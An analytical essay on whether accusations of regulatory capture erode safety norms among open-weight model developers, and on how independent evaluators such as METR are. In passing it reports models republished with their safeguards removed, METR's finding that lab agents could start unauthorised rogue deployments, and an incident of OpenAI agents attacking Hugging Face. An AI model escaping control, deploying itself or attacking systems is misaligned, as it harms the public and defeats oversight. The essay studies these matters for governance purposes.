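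Suppose there are 100 developers, numbered 0 to 99, and each holds back a dangerous model only while the number of others doing so is at least its own number. Number 0 would hold back alone, number 40 needs 40 others, and number 99 needs all the others. If all 100 hold back, each sees 99 others doing the same, and none has a reason to change.

Then number 0 reads that the danger is a marketing invention, believes it and publishes. Number 99, who needs 99 others to hold back, now sees only 98, so he publishes too. Number 98 needs 98 others and sees 97. This continues down to number 1, who needs one other and has none, so a single change of mind has ended the norm.

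The damage depends on who defects first, meaning who first stops holding back:

| First to defect | Others who follow | Still holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Number 90 | 91 to 99 | 90 developers |
| Number 50 | 51 to 99 | 50 developers |
| Number 10 | 11 to 99 | 10 developers |
| Number 0 | 1 to 99 | None |

Losing Number 90, who was never very committed, does the norm little harm. Number 0 would have held back whatever the others did, presumably because she believed the warning, and the charge challenges that belief. The charge can therefore do more damage by persuading one committed developer than by persuading several waverers.

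In a different group of 100 developers, one defection would have little effect. Suppose 50 hold back whatever happens, and the other 50 hold back as long as at least 40 others do. If one developer defects, each of the rest still sees 98 others holding back, so no one else defects. It would take 60 defections to make the conditional developers stop holding back.

Small differences in what people require can also separate a fragile group from a stable one. If each numbered developer needed one fewer companion, losing number 0 would change nothing, because number 99 would be content with 98 others. A second defection would start the collapse. The average threshold differs by only about one between the two groups, so an observer who knew only that average couldn't have predicted which group would fall apart.

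Real people don't apply a rule so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome of a threshold model less sensitive to small changes in the group. The total collapse in the example is therefore an extreme case. But a less sensitive outcome could still be a steady decline that no single developer could stop.

The examples also assume that developers know how many others are holding back. In practice, few people hear about a model that its maker decided not to upload to Hugging Face. If 95 developers hold back and five publish, the public record consists mostly of the five. Conditional developers may wrongly conclude that the norm has collapsed and publish their own models, helping to cause the collapse.

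It also matters whether they count the large labs. Anthropic holds that slowing down makes little sense unless its rivals do the same, so it has a high number in this scheme and can't reassure other developers who also won't hold back alone. If the first publisher of a dangerous model does most of the harm, the others adding their own releases increases the danger from that model only a little. The loss of restraint matters more for the next dangerous model, because fewer developers will withhold it.

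Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe how norms spread among states before they are strong enough to survive such losses. In the first stage, emergence, committed people try to persuade others that some conduct is wrong. If enough states agree, a cascade begins in which others follow, partly because they want to be respected. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, and few still argue about it, as with women's right to vote.

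The charge can do the most damage while a norm is emerging and still depends on the people arguing for it. Once people take a norm for granted, they rarely ask who first proposed it or what that person gained. Norms about withholding powerful models are new. Developers still argue about what these norms require, and the best-known advocates are companies with products to sell.

### A respectable excuse

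Some developers want to publish regardless of the arguments, and the charge gives them a better-sounding reason than ambition. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why young offenders break rules that they mostly accept. They found that many delinquents felt guilty and admired honest people, which suggests that the delinquents had not rejected ordinary morality. Sykes and Matza argued that the offenders had instead learned excuses for setting a rule aside in a particular case.

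Sykes and Matza argued that excuses can "precede deviant behavior and make deviant behavior possible", because they quiet the conscience in advance. In one technique, which they called condemning the condemners, the offender shifts attention from the act to the motives of those who disapprove, dismissing them as "hypocrites, deviants in disguise, or impelled by personal spite". A developer who answers every warning with a remark about Anthropic's share price is using the same technique, whether or not the remark is true.

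Developers can use Sykes and Matza's other techniques too. They might deny responsibility by saying that someone else would have published the same model within a month, or deny injury by saying that the model adds nothing to what criminals can already download. Sykes and Matza observed that offenders find it easier to ignore a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract, as almost all victims of a future cyberattack are. Developers can also appeal to loyalty to a group, such as the open-source community.

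Publishing weights is legal, and these arguments may be right. Sykes and Matza studied how excuses free people to act, not whether the excuses are valid, so we can't use their theory to decide whether a developer should hold back.

An outsider can sometimes tell whether an objection is a reason or an excuse by seeing whether it changes with the speaker. A developer who ignores Anthropic because of its commercial motive should give more weight to the precautions that Moonshot AI and Z.AI have taken with their own open-weight models. If she dismisses those too, and can't name any evidence that would change her mind, Anthropic's motive probably wasn't what persuaded her. It is harder to find out whether the excuse caused the act, because researchers usually hear people's justifications after they have acted.

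An excuse also works only if others accept it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model to win attention, her peers may think less of her. But if they believe that safety norms protect a cartel, they may admire her for defying it. Publishing then does less harm to her reputation, and developers who were hesitating will want more others to hold back before they do so themselves, which raises their numbers in the example of the numbered developers.

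### Arguments that strengthen a norm and arguments that erode it

Not all criticism damages a norm. In *Things we lost in the fire*, Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute about international norms. People who dispute a norm's application accept the norm but argue about what it requires in a particular case, while people who dispute its validity argue that it doesn't deserve to be followed. For example, a government disputes the application of the ban on torture if it denies that some method of interrogation is torture, and disputes the ban's validity if it says torture is sometimes right.

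An argument about how to apply a norm can strengthen it, because both sides reaffirm the norm and come to understand it more clearly, while an argument about whether the norm is valid often weakens it over time. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, add that a norm stays robust under disputes about application as long as these don't become permanent. The argument over withholding models has gone on since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, so it may not meet that condition.

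The allegation that the labs propose profitable remedies is mostly about how a norm is applied. A critic can accept that developers should hold back dangerous models and still object to a low coverage threshold, or to a duty to recall weights when recall is impossible. Such objections can improve a rule, and they probably helped produce the exemptions for smaller firms in California and New York. The dispute becomes one about the norm's validity if critics conclude that "responsible" only means "closed".

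A critic who alleges that the labs feign their fears directly disputes the norm's validity. If there is no danger, developers have no reason to hold back, and no exemption or change of threshold would satisfy the critic.

The allegation that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can take either form. Critics who worry about deepfakes or military uses of AI generally want developers to show more restraint, so they are arguing about which harms the norm should cover. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the monitoring group AlgorithmWatch, makes a more damaging claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. A developer who accepts this may treat each new warning as part of the strategy, so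 further warnings make her less inclined to hold back.

The allegation of a single network concerns who made the rules and who checks them, not the danger or the content of the rules. But it could do more than the others to turn a dispute about applying the rules into one about their validity. In the recent cases that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, this shift came from a perception that international institutions' procedures were unfair. A developer who believes that the labs, their funders and their evaluators all answer to one another has nowhere to take an ordinary complaint about a threshold, and may reject the whole system instead.

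These findings come from disputes between states, which have treaties and courts to argue about. Independent developers have hardly any shared institutions, so they may reject a norm sooner. In the older cases that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, the outcome depended more on how powerful the challengers were. The people who contest AI safety norms include an adviser to the US President and some of the richest investors in the industry.

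## Do independent developers still follow safety norms?

If the charge of regulatory capture has weakened safety norms, fewer independent developers should now be following them. Developers who follow them test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it and document its limits. They keep hazardous material out of the training data, forbid harmful uses in the licence, and require people to accept conditions before downloading the model. Sometimes they don't publish the model at all.

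Researchers have counted several of these practices on Hugging Face, but most of the counts mix Google and Alibaba with students and hobbyists. Most independent developers also can't follow some of the practices. A student who adapts a company's model can't filter the original training data. She can only test, document, restrict or withhold her own version.

### What developers write about their models

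A model on Hugging Face usually comes with a model card, a page where the developer describes what the model does and what might go wrong. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had safety fields. But the safety information was often only a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how the model was tested. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards of many kinds and found that they often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth.

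The amount of safety information in a model card depends on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards cover many safety topics, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models cover few. Download counts explained less than 1% of the differences in how fully developers documented safety and use, so users don't seem to avoid models with sparse documentation.

The cards of less popular models contain less. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 97,900 models automatically and found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them and technical limitations for 16.7%. The real shares are probably higher, because the check found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that it missed information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, including the one for the image generator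 Stable Diffusion.

Most independent developers publish adapted models, and these have shorter model cards than the originals. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. On average, an original's card was about twice as long as the card of a model adapted from it. About 30% of adapted models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the developers let their software write the card. That shows little effort but not hostility to the norm, since somebody who adapts a model for their own use may not expect anyone else to read the card.

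### Restrictions on use and access

Some developers choose a licence that allows any use except a list of harmful ones, such as fraud or writing malware. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models. Of the almost 650,000 that stated a licence, 12.1% had one with restrictions of this kind, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence without them.

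McDuff and colleagues also ran a free website that helps people write a restrictive licence. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to write 308 licences for projects ranging from medical analysis to cameras for ships. Clauses against disinformation were among the most common choices. The number is tiny next to 650,000, but the site had little advertising and nobody had to use it.

Licence restrictions do little if later developers drop them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to models to the software built with them. Most restrictive terms disappeared along the way, and 91.1% of the software had a permissive licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of original and adapted models in 320,065 pairs. The licences differed in only about 15% of pairs, where they also tended to become looser, but many of the originals had no restrictions to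 drop.

Even a licence that remains in place may not bind anyone. McDuff and colleagues found hardly any tools for checking whether users obey the terms. Chae and colleagues doubt that American courts would enforce a usage policy that users never accepted. Only 21.2% of the 500 models they studied had a usage policy mentioned in their documentation. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

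A developer can also require people to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading a model. Longpre and colleagues found that models with this requirement drew about 3.6% of downloads in 2025 and almost none before 2023. The best-known example is Meta's Llama series, so the rise is better evidence about large companies than about hobbyists.

Nobody counts the models that developers keep back. The documented cases of delay come from companies, such as Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

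### Testing and filtering before release

Developers rarely report the tests that matter most for an open-weight model, those that try to undo its safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documents for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a text model in 2025. Six organisations mentioned removing harmful material from training data, in anything from a sentence to a full section. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when users tamper with the model. None mentioned releasing a model in stages.

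Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may take safety measures without reporting them. But the ten developers they studied were mostly large companies with staff to do the work and write it up, so there is little reason to expect more from a hobbyist. Z.AI was one of the ten, and its report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that the researchers looked for. It later decided to release GLM-5.3 in stages, which suggests that an open-weight company can adopt a safety practice while the argument about capture continues.

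EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights, is the clearest example of an open developer pursuing safety in its own way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's work with Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on filtering training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

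The filter first searched for suspicious words and passed about 92% of the documents in the main training set without further checks. The strictest version discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and knew much less about the dangerous ones. Their knowledge of the dangerous subjects stayed low even when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Defences that developers add after training failed much sooner. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and no defence the researchers tried could resist an attack that combined supplying this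 information with retraining.

It is also unclear how well filtering works on other models and subjects. Casper and colleagues note that it did not work when OpenAI applied a version of it to gpt-oss. They doubt that it can separate the knowledge needed to attack computers from the knowledge needed to defend them.

In a blog post about its *Deep Ignorance* research, EleutherAI argues that most existing safeguards could plausibly work only when people use a model through a service its developer monitors. The large labs make nearly the same point about open weights but conclude that developers should keep dangerous models closed, while EleutherAI looked for a way to make open ones safer. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI also took part in the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco in November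 2024. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), list participants from Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Mozilla.

### Models republished without their safeguards

Some developers violate safety norms by deliberately removing safeguards from models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. A language model classified them, so some borderline cases may be wrong. The originals and copies together make up well under 1% of the more than 2 million public models on the site, but this share slightly understates how common the practice is, since many of those 2 million never had safeguards to remove.

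At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its models, but other accounts' copies are still available. These models can therefore stay in circulation even if very few people ignore the norm.

Not everyone who builds or uses models without safeguards wants to cause harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. A person who wants a model that will write violent fiction may not think they are breaking any norm about dangerous capabilities. Money is also a motive, since one commercial service commissioned a model without safeguards and sells access to others.

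### What developers say

Developers had reasons for not policing the use of their work before the current dispute over AI safety norms. In 2022 David Widder, Dawn Nafus and colleagues published interviews with contributors to an open-source deepfake project, a study that *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) includes in its review. The contributors appealed to the freedom to run software for any purpose, a founding principle of free software. Some also thought that technology was neutral, or that somebody would build such tools anyway. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and these arguments don't depend on what OpenAI or Anthropic wants.

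Other developers don't think of safety in the labs' terms. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports interviews with people who build software on top of AI models. When asked about "AI safety", participants talked about concrete technical failures in their own products. An argument over whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger of extinction may not affect what these developers do, because concern about extinction was never their reason for doing it.

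On the podcast ChinaTalk in September 2026, Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, discussed Amodei's call to slow down. He argued that nobody can measure the frontier, so it is hard to say what pacing would involve, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. He expected a few years of unreported hacking incidents and didn't think an AI breaking into someone's bank account was far-fetched. But he called human extinction "a very, very big jump" from there and objected to the people pushing that claim. His objections are to the claims themselves and don't depend on the labs having a commercial interest in them.

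Another speaker, the writer Jasmine Sun, described something closer to the effect that critics of the charge fear. She said that people on the American left who distrusted AI companies had long distrusted safety campaigners too, because they saw both as part of one Silicon Valley tribe. In her view, the attack on Hugging Face persuaded newspaper editors, who had dismissed the warnings as speculative for years, because it had really happened. This is one writer's impression of politicians and journalists, and developers may differ.

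Some of the people who have done most to make open models safer think they should have been more worried. About a year after *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he could have made the risks clearer. He plans to write about his research as a case study in avoiding well-meant safety work that does more harm than good. He still thinks open-weight models could benefit independent safety researchers in many ways.

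### What has the charge itself caused?

No published study seems to have asked independent developers whether the charge of regulatory capture changed what they release. The closest before-and-after evidence is a few measurements that researchers took at different dates. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared Hugging Face model cards up to 2022 with those up to 2024, and other studies tracked licences and the disclosure of training data.

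| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with a risk section that contains real information | 92% of 4,546 such cards, up to 2022 | 15% of 64,116, up to 2024 | *The AI Model Risk Catalog* |
| Models under a licence that restricts harmful uses | Over 20%, end of 2023 | 12.1%, 2025 | McDuff and colleagues |
| Downloads of popular models whose licence has a usage policy | 14.5%, 2023 | 9.7%, 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
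| Downloads of popular models that disclose their training data | 79%, up to 2022 | 39%, 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |

The number of developers who follow the norm seems to have grown, even though these shares fell at roughly the time the charge spread, after 2023. The cards with real risk information rose from 4,179 to 9,668. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted about 40,000 models and software projects under restrictive licences at the end of 2023, and the 12.1% in 2025 comes to about 78,000 models. If many newcomers arrived and let their software write the card, the share would fall even if nobody who used to follow the norm had stopped.

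Documentation may even have improved among the most popular models. An analysis of 32,000 model cards, cited in *RiskRAG* (2025), found sections on risks and limitations for 39% of the 100 most-downloaded models. In 2026, Chae and colleagues found a much higher share, 75.2%, though they used a different definition and a larger group of models.

A few companies could account for the fall in restrictive licences. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied, and Alibaba publishes them under licences that don't restrict use. Because most people keep the licence of the model they adapt, Alibaba's choice of licence could lower the share of restrictive licences even if no hobbyist changed their mind about restricting use.

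Training data disclosure is a useful comparison because the open-source movement itself asks for it. A developer who thinks the labs invented safety norms to hurt open models has no reason to stop disclosing training data, yet the disclosure figure halved. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more valuable. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that documentation got worse as new models appeared faster. Commercial competition and haste would also affect safety documentation, regardless of what developers thought of Anthropic.

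The number of models republished without safeguards rose sharply soon after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025. Developers had published about 89 new originals a month over the 22 months before November, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. But software that automates the removal of safeguards came out at almost the same time, and 10a Labs attributes most of the increase to it. In November people used it for 132 new models, 55.5% of the month's total. That leaves about 106 made in other ways, not far above the earlier average. Models made in other ways also became more common over the winter, so the software doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the largest change was that the work now required less skill.

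Lack of skill and money can also stop developers who want to be careful. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature. Filtering used a small fraction of EleutherAI's computing power, but it still took 80 advanced chips a day and a half, which few students could afford.

Developers may choose an open-source licence because they believe in openness, whether or not they think safety norms serve incumbents. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that rule out particular fields of use. A developer who publishes under an ordinary open-source licence may therefore be following the open-source movement's older norm rather than rejecting the newer safety norm.

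If accusing the labs of capture made developers careless, the loudest accusers should have the weakest safety practices. LeCun made the accusation repeatedly while he worked at Meta, but Meta's model cards cover safety more fully than most, and its Llama licence forbids harmful uses. Alibaba hasn't been prominent in the dispute, and its model cards and licences contain much less about safety and harmful uses. Two companies are weak evidence, and Meta's lawyers may have influenced its licence more than its scientists' opinions did. EleutherAI has also defended open weights in public and still done safety work that takes substantial resources.

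None of this evidence isolates the effect of the charge. A researcher could do so by showing the accusation to some developers and not to others, then comparing what they publish. Tracking the same accounts before and after October 2025 would be easier but would give weaker evidence. The count of republished models ends in March 2026, and most other measurements are older, so they don't cover the much louder dispute that followed Amodei's essay in September.

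Even a good count of uploads could miss the most serious effect. A few developers could publish something dangerous and have so far chosen not to. If the charge of regulatory capture persuaded one of them to go ahead, the data would show only one more model among more than 2 million.

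## Can outside evaluators be trusted where the labs are not?

A developer who distrusts Anthropic can't check its unreleased models or its 14-day wait herself. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab, checks both and publishes the findings. She would then rely on the evaluator instead of the lab, which helps only if the evaluator deserves more trust.

### What the labs have offered

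Outside testers of closed models have mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Amodei asked in September for permanent teams that would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that such evaluators could follow the decisions behind a model and talk to staff directly.

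According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The public would still be relying on testimony, though from people with less to gain than the company.

METR was the first group to get this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing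 the redacted material.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, although Altman had promised access like an employee's. In November the company named the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo can interview, and that Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent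 company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine took most of these terms from the announcements.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to a government that can punish the bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

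### Is METR intertwined with Anthropic?

METR, whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. It became a separate organisation in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

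In the September reply that Townhall printed, Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A day later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, expanded the accusation on X, claiming that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic's shares and that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that his post drew nearly 5 million views but did not check his claims.

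His own argument doesn't support the word "payroll", because the money he describes comes from donors. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others give it free use of their models. Its donation page also rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The critics have a better case about investors, whom that rule doesn't mention.

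Their case depends on two facts about Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. The first is that his foundation holds Anthropic shares, which he has confirmed. Protos reports that *Forbes* put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be at most $7.7 billion. Bass gives the same figure as a minimum.

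The evidence for the second fact, that this money reaches METR, is thin. The American Conservative gives no date or amount for the grants it mentions from Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-backed funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation, which leaves open whether it funds METR. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names four of METR's funders: the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It adds that others have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that worries a great deal about AI. The claim that Anthropic's shareholders fund METR is plausible but unproven.

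Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president connects the company with Open Philanthropy. This matters here only if Open Philanthropy funds METR, and evidence of that funding is missing.

METR does employ former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as El Destape reports. METR disclosed in one of its reports, which Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats a *New York Post* claim that Christiano was once Amodei's housemate. Even if true, this claim concerns the head of METR's former parent organisation, not anyone who now evaluates Anthropic.

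The American Conservative's other claim, that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, is wrong. Anthropic announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building the capacity to evaluate models. These are planned investments, partly funded by Accenture itself, so they don't show what an evaluation costs.

Accenture is still much less independent than METR. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help other firms adopt Claude. Accenture's evaluators would therefore be embarrassing a business partner if they published findings that made Anthropic look bad.

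### What METR has written about the labs

METR's published work is better evidence about its independence than its friendships are. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and agreed with the conclusion. But the review also included caveats that an evaluator who wanted only to reassure the public would have left out. METR wrote that it had taken many of the company's claims on good faith, and that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

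The next review was harsher. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this, and the first fault it listed was a lack of analytical rigor. METR later published an updated review with an appendix explaining the differences, and kept the original public. Three months after the first version, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in half a year, according to its *Updates* page. Its criticism of Anthropic evidently didn't deter donors.

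METR has also examined Anthropic's competitors. Staff who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring found new weaknesses, as did staff in a similar exercise at OpenAI. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* warned that agents inside four large companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without permission. In it, METR thanked the companies for allowing it more editorial independence than in previous evaluations.

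The most important test of outside evaluators is METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic is speeding up its own research. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding, published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, embarrassed the company, though some investors probably liked hearing that its models were improving quickly.

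Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Eighteen months earlier she had been a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy (Transformer, *We need to know what's happening with AI*). That is just the sort of background Sacks complains about, but it didn't stop her from criticising Anthropic.

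The same report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

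His reason is fair, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. He added that this assessment began before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work. Its terms allowed any non-public information to be redacted, so there is not yet a comparable report under the narrower rules for embedded staff.

Some people worry more about METR's small size than about its personal ties. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on OpenAI's premises to understand what roughly 1,200 agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the Anthropic arrangement, "Six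 people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

### Four ways to depend on a lab

An evaluator can depend on a lab through payment, access the lab can withdraw, shared staff and donors, or shared beliefs. A rule that fixes one kind of dependence usually does nothing for the others, though critics tend to treat them as one problem.

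| Kind of dependence | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Rules that reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | Anthropic pays directly | A central fund and fixed fees |
| Access | Anthropic grants it and could end it | The same, with fewer rights to publish | A legal right of entry |
| Staff and donors | Former lab employees, shared offices, disputed donors | A joint business around Claude | Withdrawal from conflicted cases, waiting periods between jobs, full donor lists |
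| Beliefs | Both worry about catastrophe | Probably weak | Tests that others can repeat, evaluators with different views |

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators not belong to frontier companies, do other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on what they find. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes these as minimum conditions. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic makes the second hard for it to meet. The third is weaker than it looks, because a company can pay a fixed fee and still replace an evaluator whose findings it dislikes the next year.

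A contract cannot fully secure access for evaluators while the lab is free to cancel it. Until a law gives evaluators a right of entry, a lab could publish the terms in advance and agree that the evaluator may announce any early termination. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits and redactions, as CNA reports. METR staff had earlier contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Their help was useful, but someone else should judge whether METR meets the standard.

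Shared staff are hard to avoid because few people outside the labs understand the most capable models, and the labs can hire those who do. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, politics or philosophy. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to soften criticism of the labs. A waiting period of a year or two between the jobs would help, but it would make evaluators even harder to recruit.

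Shared beliefs could bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from money. An evaluator who needs the lab's next contract will tend to overlook its faults, while one who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone could be strict with the lab but also too ready to see danger in any powerful model, including an open-weight one. The second bias matters more to an independent developer because it affects what METR would tell her about her own work.

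Disclosure forms will not reveal that bias, and people with no view on the danger are unlikely to spend their careers measuring it. It helps if evaluators say beforehand what result would change their minds. It also helps if others can repeat the test, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

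### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent air and water pollution readings to the regulator.

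The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under different rules, under which each factory got a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the readings (back-checks). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

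Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new rules, so the rules changed auditors' behavior and did not just select more honest auditors.

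Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by a modest average of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than what factories usually paid, and some of the old cheating may have happened because the usual fees were too low to cover a proper audit.

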